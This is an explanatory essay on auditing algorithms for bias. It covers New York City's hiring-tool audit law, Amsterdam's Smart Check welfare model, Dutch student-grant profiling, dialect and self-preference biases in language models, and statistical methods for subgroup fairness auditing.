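Nobody knows how many employers break the law. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, although nearly all of them use software to manage applications. But employers decide for themselves whether a tool meets the law's definition, so an employer with no audit may be ignoring the law or may believe it does not apply. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

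The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can impose penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged its enforcement ineffective. The Comptroller's staff had made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. The staff also reviewed 32 companies whose published audits the department had already checked, and found at least 17 potential problems where the department had found one.

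The department agreed to carry out ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits.) It declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to look for violations that nobody had complained about, saying it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. But rejected applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool if the employer never told them it existed.

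Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's briefing from November, describes a department with more money and staff, a new research division and an interest in algorithmic decisions. The law has also had some effect without enforcement. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some New York employers had avoided the tools altogether. Avoiding them protects applicants from a biased tool, but recruiters can still be biased.

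Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) compares the different approaches other states have chosen. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against a protected group, and from using zip codes as a stand-in for one. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to notify people about the tools but not to audit them, though courts may take anti-bias testing into account.

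### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Weak enforcement and poor data explain many of New York's problems, so we can learn little from them about what a careful known-bias audit can achieve. Amsterdam's welfare department came much closer to a fair test. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications an investigator should examine. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of their investigations of applications found nothing wrong. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups.

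Smart Check used 15 variables, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, but not sex, nationality or age. The city also avoided postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. It chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. It consulted outside experts and a council of welfare recipients and their advocates. The council persuaded the city to drop some variables but called for an end to the project in March 2022, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

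For its main fairness metric, the city chose the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged:

false positive share = people wrongly flagged / everyone in the group

The city ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts then re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that the model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch applicants, a relative difference of about 30%. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few organisations do before they introduce a model, and found that these instead affected women and Dutch nationals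 more often.

Amsterdam then reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more than others. It reduced the weight of non-Western applicants with problems and raised the weight of those without, and did the reverse for Western applicants. For example, if investigators had found problems with 60 of 100 non-Western applicants, giving those 60 cases a weight of 0.83 and the other 40 a weight of 1.25 would make each set count as 50. The model would then no longer learn that applicants in this group are more likely than not to have problems. After the reweighting, the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate. The city did not try to correct the gap between men and women.

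Based on its tests, the city stated in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, under *Researchworthiness*, that the model treated groups more equally than current practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in the spring and summer of 2023. The table shows which groups were more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

| Stage | By nationality | By sex |
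|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch applicants | Women |
| First model, past applications | Non-Dutch applicants, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Almost no difference | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch applicants | Women, by 22% |

The pilot also led to more investigations, and the model was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. Members of the team wanted another year to improve the model. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. He later said he could not have justified continuing with a biased algorithm. The city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. It went back to relying on caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found biased.

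### Listed and unlisted groups in Amsterdam

The reversal in the Smart Check pilot involved sex and nationality, and the city was already checking both, so the case is not proof that audits overlook biases nobody thought of. The city had equalized the errors on one set of applications in testing, but the balance did not hold on another set in live use.

Lighthouse Reports could not establish why the errors moved from one group to the other. One known fault explains the excess of investigations but not this shift. More than half of the cases in the training data warranted investigation, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients, so the model's threshold was probably too low for ordinary applicants. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags.

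Chance may have contributed to the gap. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would be 18.3%, or 146 women compared with 120 men. The standard error of the difference would be about 1.9 percentage points, so the 3.3-point gap would be less than two standard errors. The real numbers of men and women may have been different, but a pilot of this size could not measure such a gap precisely. The same caution applies to the tests that had made the reweighted model look fair. The labels were also uncertain because, as the city admitted, deciding whether a case was worth investigating was partly subjective.

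Parenthood is the better example of an unlisted bias. The city later confirmed that it had not checked for bias against parents. Lighthouse Reports did check, by sending its own tests to city officials, who ran them on the confidential records. The first model was already more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and the reweighting, which was meant to correct a bias affecting one listed group, widened that gap.

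Even so, the journalists found this bias by adding a group to the list. They had reason to add it because they had previously investigated a similar system in Rotterdam that was biased against parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had raised a harder problem before the pilot. He warned that treating migrants equally overall would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain postcodes. Nobody has shown whether he was right, because the city gave Lighthouse Reports results for one characteristic at a time.

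### Dialect, authorship and context

Language models have more ways to tell people apart than a model with 15 variables, because every feature of a text, including its dialect, can affect the answer. *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions about People Based on Their Dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on short texts in African American English and standard American English, including pairs with the same meaning. Without mentioning race, the researchers asked the models what the writer was like, what job they might do, and how a court should treat them.

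The models linked the African American English texts to more negative traits and less prestigious jobs. In one test, the models had to convict or acquit a defendant, given only one statement by the defendant. They convicted 68.7% of the time when the statement was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. In another test, the models had to choose between life imprisonment and death for a defendant who had committed murder. They chose death 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

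When the researchers asked about Black people directly, the newer models gave much more favourable answers. Training with human feedback had reduced the open stereotypes but not the hidden ones, so an auditor who only varied the stated race would have seen an improvement. The trials were artificial, and the newest model in the study was GPT-4, now several generations old. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) tested more recent models in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* and again found prejudice in both descriptions and decisions. But the bias was stronger when the prompt named the dialect than when the text was written in it, so hidden cues are not always more harmful than explicit ones.

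An audit like New York's compares outcomes for real applicants of different races, so it might detect dialect prejudice, but averaging across all Black applicants could dilute the effect. Suppose a tool selects 20% of Black applicants who write in dialect and 50% of all other applicants. If a fifth of Black applicants write in dialect, the tool selects 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 20%, or 44%, of Black applicants overall. The impact ratio is 0.88, which satisfies the four-fifths rule, even though Black applicants who write in dialect have less than half the chance of everyone else.

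Some biases don't correspond to any protected group. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, asked language models to choose between résumés written by people and versions written by a language model. Most models preferred their own writing, even when the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own résumés. Simple measures that made it harder for a model to recognise its own text cut the bias by more than half.

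No statute protects people who write their own résumés. They could use a chatbot, but they can't know which model an employer uses, and the preference has nothing to do with how well they would do the job. An audit by race and sex would detect the preference only if one group used the favoured model more than another.

A tester can also check the right groups but in an unrealistic setting. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, studied hiring decisions by models including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Earlier studies had suggested that a simple instruction not to discriminate could remove bias in short, artificial prompts. Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.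 Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, always in favour of Black over white candidates and women over men.

This result resembles Amsterdam's reversal more than the dialect case. Race and sex are on every standard list, but the bias went unseen because the test left out part of the system. The direction of the bias also differs from what An, Huang and colleagues found for Black men when they had models score résumés, so an auditor can't assume that a finding from one hiring prompt will hold for another.

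### The blind-spot argument

Buyl and De Bie argue in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) that we should generally expect such omissions, because methods for measuring and correcting bias work on biases that somebody has already anticipated or discovered. Companies told researchers that they had tools for known biases but only hunches about where to look for others. One technology worker said that "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online". Checklists can help people anticipate more biases, but Buyl and De Bie think it safe to assume that some blind spots will always remain, so nobody can guarantee that a system has no bias.

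Buyl and De Bie add that some biases arise only after a system goes into use, because the people it is used on change over time or differ from those in the training data. A developer who tested before then would miss these biases, however long the list of biases to check. Buyl and De Bie therefore want systems to always be open to analysis and criticism, and they support European rules that require monitoring after launch.

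The argument establishes a limit on what an auditor can certify. An auditor who finds no disparity between men and women can report that finding but cannot conclude that the tool "is free from bias", although employers and vendors sometimes describe their New York audits in such terms. The argument does not establish how many serious harms go undetected. An audit may also partly detect a bias that is not on its list. For example, dialect prejudice would partly show up as a racial disparity if enough Black applicants wrote in dialect.

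### One model, several verdicts

Even for a group on the list, the auditor's conclusion can depend on the metric. Lighthouse Reports calculated four metrics for Amsterdam's first model from the same decisions.

| Metric | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Group that looks worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of the group that it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
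| Share of those with nothing to investigate that it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

An auditor who used the last metric would conclude that the model flagged Dutch applicants too readily. As with the invented employer, the metrics conflict because the groups differ. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data warranted investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch. A smaller share of the non-Dutch flags was therefore wrong, even though the model was far more likely to flag an innocent non-Dutch applicant than an innocent Dutch one. Those percentages came from human judgements, so they may be biased too.

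The city preferred to count wrongly flagged people because an unnecessary investigation harms the person investigated. That was reasonable, but when the reweighting narrowed the gap the city was watching, the gap in the last row grew substantially.

Two auditors can disagree even when they measure the same thing. Galdon Clavell and colleagues trained a model on US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year and assessed it with several published methods. IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit compared how often the model predicted a high income for white and non-white people. The two rates differed by 7.2 percentage points, which was unbiased by the thresholds in the toolkit's demonstration, but their ratio was 1.56, which was biased. The rates must have been about 20% and 13%, so the gap was small in absolute terms but large relative to the lower rate.

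New York's method uses a ratio, so it also showed bias, with an impact ratio of 0.61 on a separate part of the data. Metrics based on errors showed almost no difference by race. Galdon Clavell's company, Eticas, sells a rival form of audit that also compares a system's data with the general population, and the paper presents these conflicts between metrics as a reason to adopt it. But the conflicts follow from arithmetic, whether or not the company's method is better. A developer who is allowed to choose the metric after seeing the results can therefore often find one that the system passes.

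### The case for known-bias audits

Many organisations have not done even a simple audit. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias. When the journalists tested Rotterdam's system, they found bias against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch. Checking sex and parenthood, two obvious characteristics, was enough to find bias in the system, which the city eventually suspended.

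An impact ratio is also easy to calculate. It requires only each person's group and the tool's decision, so anyone with that data can recalculate it. Many other fairness metrics also require knowing who would have been good at the job. Buyl and De Bie identify this as a limitation because that information is lacking, and the available labels may themselves reflect past discrimination.

A fixed list also lets outsiders compare one product with another, or one year with the next. Buolamwini and Gebru tested every face-analysis product on the same photographs and groups, so no company could blame its poor result on an unusual test. The follow-up audit used the same list, so it could measure the improvement in the companies' corrected versions. New York has so far lost much of this advantage. In 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which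 is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the law requires.

Audits for known biases can also test the human decisions that are the alternative to an algorithm. Amsterdam discovered its caseworkers' bias only because it applied the same test to them as to the model. Jiahao Chen, an ethical AI consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff when nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

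Audits for known biases can still be useful despite their blind spots. Buyl and De Bie conclude that fairness methods can remain valuable as part of a broader solution, and they note that many of the difficulties come from fairness itself rather than from AI. The Amsterdam pilot supports them. The city decided to stop the pilot because of an audit that checked live applications for bias by sex and nationality.

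New York offers much weaker support, because an employer can meet every requirement of Local Law 144 without changing its tool. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws cover more groups, standardise the format of audits, and require employers to send each audit to a public archive and keep old audits available. These changes would make audits easier to compare and harder for employers to replace unnoticed. They would not have led Amsterdam to notice the results for parents unless someone had included parenthood among the characteristics to test.

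## Could an audit cover every possible bias in the output?

Adding parenthood to Amsterdam's list would have exposed one more bias. Dolata and colleagues asked for an audit against all possible biases, which would require a list that nobody could write. The list would have to include more than facts about the people whom a system judges. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a textbook chapter, describes a study of juvenile courts in Louisiana, where judges imposed sentences that were 7% longer on average in the week after an upset loss by Louisiana State University's football team. The effect was greater for Black defendants and came entirely from judges who had studied at that university. An auditor checking for bias by race, sex and age would have had no reason to check the effect of football results as well.

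Even with a complete list of characteristics, the auditor would have to check combinations of them, because a system can treat women fairly on average and parents fairly on average but treat mothers unfairly.

### Counting subgroups and false alarms

Suppose the list contains k yes-or-no characteristics. To define a subgroup, an auditor can require a yes, require a no, or ignore the answer for each characteristic. This gives 3ᵏ combinations, or 3ᵏ − 1 subgroups after leaving out the combination that ignores everything. Two characteristics, such as sex and being over 50, produce eight subgroups. Ten produce 59,048, and twenty produce about 3.5 billion.

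By convention, a difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. About 5% of tests on a perfectly fair system will therefore give false alarms. An auditor who tested all 59,048 subgroups would get about 2,950 false alarms on average.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5% or less, but real disparities become harder to detect. Suppose an employer interviews 50% of all applicants but only 40% of a subgroup of 200 people. A single test would detect the difference about 80% of the time. With a correction for 59,048 tests, it would do so only about 2% of the time. The last column of the table shows how large the subgroup would have to be to restore the 80% chance of detection.

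| Subgroups tested | Average false alarms without correction | Chance of a false alarm allowed per test after correction | People needed in the subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1 in 20 | 190 |
| 59,048 (ten characteristics) | 2,950 | 1 in 1.2 million | 830 |
| 3.5 billion (twenty characteristics) | 174 million | 1 in 70 billion | 1,440 |

Another remedy, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the subgroups that an auditor flags, which *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) calls the false flagging rate. The auditor calculates a p-value for each of the m subgroups, which is the probability that chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. The auditor then ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

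p-value ≤ rank × 0.05 / m

and flags that subgroup and all those ranked above it. If 1,000 of the 59,048 subgroups had p-values below 0.0008, the auditor would flag all of them and could expect at most about 50 to be false alarms. With Bonferroni, each would need a p-value below 0.00000085. Subgroups overlap, which can upset such procedures, but *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) proves that in large samples this one still works for yes-or-no outcomes, however the subgroups overlap. In a perfectly fair system every flag is a false alarm, so there, as *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) explains, the false flagging rate is simply the chance of flagging anyone.

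Neither correction helps with subgroups that contain hardly anyone. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics divide people into 1,048,576 subgroups, so even an employer with 100,000 applicants would have nobody in at least 90% of them. If the overall interview rate is 50% and the employer interviews two of the ten people in some subgroup, chance alone would produce a difference that large about 11% of the time. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) therefore uses a different method for small subgroups that gives a range of plausible disparities. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, recommends calculating the smallest disparity an audit could detect in a subgroup of each size. Anything smaller falls into what Ferrara calls a "no-power zone", where the absence of a significant difference is not evidence of fairness.

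### Fairness gerrymandering

An auditor who checks each characteristic separately can miss bias against combinations of them. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a population made up equally of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and a classifier that accepts only the Black men and white women. Separate checks by race and by sex would find equal acceptance rates, even though the classifier rejects every Black woman and every white man.

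| Acceptance rate | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A classifier can reject every Black woman and every white man yet accept men and women at equal rates, and Black and white people at equal rates. An audit under New York City's Local Law 144 would catch this because the law requires auditors to combine race with sex. But a classifier can pass that check and still be biased. Suppose it accepts only people who have exactly one or all three of the characteristics Black, male and over 40. If the three are independent and each applies to half the population, every group defined by two of them, such as men under 40 or Black women, has an acceptance rate of 50%. Yet the classifier accepts all Black women under 40 and no Black women over 40. The same construction works for any number of characteristics,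 so equal acceptance rates for all combinations up to some size don't guarantee equal rates for larger ones.

Kearns and colleagues propose checking every subgroup in a large family, such as all combinations of certain protected characteristics. For acceptance rates, they require that for every subgroup

subgroup's share of the population × |subgroup's rate − overall rate| ≤ γ

where γ is the amount of unfairness they tolerate. If γ is 0.005, a subgroup with 10% of the population may differ from the overall rate by 5 percentage points, and one with 1% may differ by 50. The definition allows such large gaps in small subgroups because no realistic amount of data would permit precise estimates for all of them.

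With this allowance, Kearns and colleagues don't regard the amount of data as a large obstacle. This is probably because, as the table of false alarms shows, going from ten to twenty characteristics multiplies the number of subgroups by 59,050 but less than doubles the number of people needed in a subgroup. Computation is the greater difficulty. A computer can quickly check the 59,048 subgroups that ten characteristics produce, but fifty characteristics would produce about 7 × 10²³, so an auditor would need a way to find the worst-treated subgroup without checking them all.

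Kearns and colleagues proved that finding a subgroup that a system treats unusually is as hard as finding a rule that predicts its decisions better than guessing, a well-known problem in machine learning. Suppose a system accepts 50% of people overall but only 30% of a subgroup that makes up a fifth of the population. It must then accept 55% of everyone else. Someone who predicts "rejected" for the subgroup and "accepted" for everyone else will be right 58% of the time (0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 55%), compared with 50% for guessing. Conversely, if a rule based on protected characteristics predicts the decisions better than guessing, the system must have an unusual acceptance rate for either the people the rule predicts will be accepted or those it predicts will be rejected.

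Finding an unfairly treated subgroup therefore means finding a rule that predicts somewhat better than guessing, even if no rule predicts perfectly. Computer scientists call this weak agnostic learning. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can always do it, even for subgroups defined by simple combinations of yes-or-no characteristics. But this is a worst-case result, and ordinary machine-learning methods often find good rules in real data. When they do, an auditor can use them to find unfairly treated subgroups.

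### An algorithm that works in practice

Kearns and colleagues turned this into a method for training fairer models, as a game between a "Learner" and an "Auditor", both of which are programs:

1. The Learner trains the most accurate model it can.
2. The Auditor looks for the subgroup that the models trained so far treat most unfairly on average.
3. The Learner trains another model, with a penalty for unfairness to the subgroups already found.
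4. The two programs repeat steps 2 and 3, often thousands of times. The final classifier picks one of the trained models at random for each decision.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, tested the method on four datasets, using false positive rates. In one, the task was to predict which of 1,994 US communities had high rates of violent crime. Subgroups could depend on 18 characteristics, mostly racial composition. Without a fairness requirement, the model misclassified 12% of communities and its unfairness was 0.026, equivalent to a gap of 26 percentage points for a subgroup with a 10% share. The method reduced unfairness to below 0.005 but raised the error rate to 16%.

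The researchers also tried equalizing false positive rates for one characteristic at a time. On three of the four datasets, this left considerably more unfairness among subgroups than their own method did, so gerrymandering can arise in ordinary models without anyone intending it. On the fourth, which covered law students, the simpler approach did almost as well.

The corrections sometimes moved unfairness from one group to another, as happened in Amsterdam. In one run on the crime data, communities with many white and relatively few Black residents had the highest false positive rates at first. By the seventh round, predominantly Black communities had the highest rates, and by the thirteenth the pattern had reversed again. These swings shrank as training continued.

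The Auditor uses a shortcut that can overlook the worst subgroup, so the true unfairness may be greater than the method reports. When the researchers allowed only two characteristics and checked 400 subgroups directly, they found that the largest violation had fallen from 0.028 to below 0.0028, which is reassuring for that case. On a dataset about income, the method had not settled after about 180,000 rounds. All the tests used the same records for training and evaluation, so they don't show how fairly the models would treat new people. The Auditor also searches only combinations of the characteristics it is given, so it could not have found Amsterdam's bias against parents in records that did not mention children.

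### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, independently developed a similar guarantee for models that predict probabilities. A model is calibrated for a group if its predictions match what happens: among the members to whom it gives a 40% chance of repaying a loan, about 40% repay. Multicalibration requires this for every subgroup S in a large collection and for every predicted value v:

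|v − average true probability among members of S with prediction v| ≤ α

where α is a small permitted error.

For example, suppose 50 people in a poor neighbourhood have a 70% chance of repaying a loan and 50 have a 10% chance. A model that gives all 100 people a 40% chance is perfectly calibrated for the neighbourhood. But a bank that lends only to people above 60% would refuse everyone, including the 50 who are likely to repay. Suppose those 50 can be identified from the data, perhaps because they have repaid earlier loans, and the collection includes them as a subgroup. A multicalibrated model must then give them a chance of about 70%.

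The training method repeatedly looks for a subgroup in which a predicted value doesn't match the actual outcomes, and corrects those predictions. Each correction brings the model closer to the truth, so multicalibration barely reduces accuracy, unlike the method of Kearns and colleagues. The number of records needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of subgroups, if each subgroup makes up at least a certain share of the population. Twenty characteristics therefore require about twice as many records as ten. However, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that finding the mismatches is as hard in the worst case as weak agnostic learning. They also acknowledge that a small sample can't guarantee calibration for every conceivable subgroup, because that would require essentially perfect predictions.

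Multicalibration is already in commercial use. In live tests, the version described in *MCGrad* (2025) significantly outperformed Platt scaling, a standard way of adjusting predicted probabilities, for 24 of 27 models. This shows that multicalibration can work at scale, but better predictions don't necessarily lead to fairer outcomes.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues make clear that multicalibration also does not address unfair data. For example, more accurate cost predictions would not have corrected the bias in the hospital tool that Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied, because Black patients had lower costs than equally sick white patients.

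The guarantee also doesn't equalize error rates, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that it shouldn't always do so. They imagine a forecaster who gives each of ten days an 80% chance of rain in one city and a 20% chance in another. It then rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The forecasts were excellent, but they gave dry days a much higher chance of rain in the first city than in the second. Kearns and colleagues would count an equivalent gap in false positives as unfair. Both methods can search an enormous number of subgroups, but someone must first decide what to look for.

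### Why "all biases" presupposes all norms

Auditors would have to choose which subgroups to check even with unlimited data and computing power. Suppose an employer accepts 50 of 100 applicants. There are about 47 trillion ways to choose 20 people from the 50 it rejected, and each choice is a subgroup with an acceptance rate of zero. Kearns and colleagues note that any imperfect classifier is similarly unfair to the group of people it misclassified, so no system that makes mistakes could pass an audit of every possible subgroup.

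We can call these groups artificial, and say that women or parents have something in common, only if we first judge which properties matter. The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved this in the 1960s. If membership of any possible group counts as a property, n people have 2ⁿ properties, and any two of them share exactly 2ⁿ⁻². Four applicants can form 16 groups (including the empty one), and every pair of applicants belongs to four of them together. Two mothers then have no more in common than a mother and a childless man. Watanabe called this the ugly duckling theorem, because by this count an ugly duckling resembles a swan as much as two swans resemble each other. Some groups may still matter more than others, but we can't find out which ones by counting what their members share.

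In *Algorithmic Bias: Senses, Sources, Solutions* (2021), the philosophers Sina Fazelpour and David Danks define bias as a systematic deviation from some norm, which may be statistical, moral or legal, so the same system can be biased by one norm and unbiased by another. For example, *Open-DeBias* (2025) cites research that found unlisted biases in the image generator Stable Diffusion, including one towards certain brands of laptop. That bias might matter to a rival manufacturer but not to someone looking for discrimination against people.

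Norms also affect the design of a test. *Testing discrimination in practice* describes an experiment in which Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman sent testers to bargain at about 150 car dealerships. Black men received final offers about $1,100 higher than white men did. The testers wore similar clothes and followed a script, but the researchers did not try to match their accents. The chapter defends this choice on the grounds that accent is part of how people understand race. Someone who considered accent separate from race would have designed a different experiment and might have measured a different gap.

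An audit for all biases would have to apply every norm at once, and many norms conflict, as equal error rates and equal precision often do. It would therefore find almost every system biased, which would not help anyone choose between systems or improve one.

### Clustering and the Dutch student-grant checks

A more practical approach is to use a program to identify groups that may be worth examining. The best-documented example concerns grants for Dutch students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023, the Education Executive Agency (DUO) used a scoring rule to help choose which students to investigate for falsely claiming to live away from home. According to Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024), investigators could visit students unannounced and question their neighbours, and DUO could reclaim the money and fine the students.

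The rule scored students by type of education, age and distance from their parents' address. A 20-year-old living 5 to 10 kilometres from their parents scored 78 (high risk) in the lowest levels of vocational education and 52 (medium risk) at university. The rule's designers relied on their "experiences" and "common sense" rather than deriving it from data, according to Amnesty International, and DUO failed to investigate properly when its own employees and students' lawyers raised concerns. After outside research confirmed the discrimination, the government apologised in 2024 to students with a non-European migration background. It later promised to reverse DUO's decisions and repay those affected.

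*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a program could have found the problem without data on ethnicity, which organisations often lack because privacy law restricts its collection. The program starts with all students in one cluster. It repeatedly splits the cluster in which risk classifications vary most into two groups of similar students, until the clusters would become too small. The researchers used 80% of the records to form the clusters and the rest to test the differences between them. Without this separation, the program would find large differences even in random data, because it looks for clusters that differ.

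The program grouped 214,599 students from 2014 into three clusters. The researchers then used national statistics to estimate how many students in each cluster had a non-European migration background.

| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 56,354 | 123,203 | 35,042 |
| Typical members | University students living far from their parents | Students in higher professional education | Vocational students living near their parents |
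| Rated "high risk" | 3% | 19% | 50% |
| Estimated to have a non-European migration background | 10% | 17% | 41% |

If students within each cluster had the same chance of a high-risk rating whatever their background, these figures would imply a rate of about 28% for students with a non-European migration background and 18% for everyone else. The results for 2019 were similar.

The program reduced the number of comparisons to three, which largely avoids false alarms. In the researchers' simulations, the Bonferroni correction prevented excess false alarms even with five clusters, but more real differences were missed. The program grouped students by the same three characteristics that the rule used, so it was bound to find that vocational students living near their parents had higher scores, which DUO already knew because it had designed the rule that way. The last row of the table revealed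 the ethnic disparity, and it came from data about migration background. Holstege and colleagues present the program as a starting point for human experts and say that it cannot establish discrimination alone. The clusters would have been most useful if they had prompted someone at DUO to ask who these vocational students were.

### User-led audits and bias bounties

Users can discover biases that experts would not think to look for. In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's picture-cropping program seemed to favour white faces over Black ones, and they tested this together by posting pictures and comparing the results. DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, studied how people make such discoveries. They asked 23 people to look for harmful behaviour in Google's image search and then keep a 14-day diary of anything similar they came across online.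 The participants submitted 160 reports with evidence, although the researchers paid them for at most six each. The reports covered race and gender but also body type, social class and politics, which auditors often leave out.

Participants' experiences of bias strongly influenced where they looked and what they noticed. This explains why users can find biases that experts miss, but it also means that any group of users will have blind spots. DeVos and colleagues deliberately recruited people from varied backgrounds, yet nobody who described themselves as very conservative volunteered. Participants also reported only potential biases. A few striking search results can't show how often a bias occurs, so someone still has to test each report on a larger sample. Participants did some of this checking in group workshops by comparing their interpretations.

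Some companies have paid outsiders to look for biases, an idea borrowed from the "bug bounties" that reward people for reporting security flaws. In 2021, Twitter held a contest for finding harms in its cropping program. The winning entry, which received $3,500, showed that the program favored faces that looked slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned. Another showed that it favored English text over Arabic. Many auditors would test for race and age, but few would think to test for slimness or the script of a caption. Bounties work only if the company gives outsiders enough access to run tests. Twitter had published the cropping model's code, but applicants usually can't experiment with an employer's screening tool or a bank's credit model.

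### Searches by language models

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used language models to propose and test biases. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built an automated search and applied it to seven models making decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. It works as follows:

1. One language model reads 30 applications and suggests characteristics that might affect decisions.
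2. For each characteristic, a language model writes two versions of many applications that differ only in that characteristic.
3. The model under test decides on both versions.
4. A statistical test with a Bonferroni correction compares how often the decision changes in each direction.
5. The search discards characteristics that the model openly gives as a reason in more than 30% of the changed decisions.

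The search found biases that earlier researchers had identified by hand. In the hiring task, all the significant gender effects favoured women and all the significant race effects favoured Black applicants. The search also found effects of English proficiency, Spanish fluency and formality of writing, which those researchers had not looked for. One model, QwQ-32B, accepted candidates at a rate 4 percentage points higher when their résumés showed better Spanish.

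Such effects are often too small for anyone to notice from individual cases. Claude Sonnet 4 approved 3.7 percentage points more loan applications when a sentence identified the applicant as belonging to a minority religion. If b decisions change in favour of one version and c in favour of the other, the test is based on

(b − c) / √(b + c)

The reported results for 2,500 applications imply that roughly 220 decisions changed in the direction of the overall bias and roughly 130 changed in the opposite direction, so no single applicant could have recognised the pattern.

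The search is much more open-ended than a fixed list, but it covers only characteristics that a language model suggests after reading the applications. The evidence for some findings is also weak, since about a third had 95% confidence intervals that included no effect. Discarding openly stated reasons makes sense for Arcuschin and colleagues, who wanted to know whether a model's explanations are complete. It would be a mistake in a fairness audit, because applicants lose just as much when the model states its reason. Arcuschin and colleagues also use "bias" to mean only a systematic preference, so a person has to decide when a preference is reasonable. Favouring Spanish speakers, for example, may be reasonable for a job that involves talking to Spanish-speaking customers.

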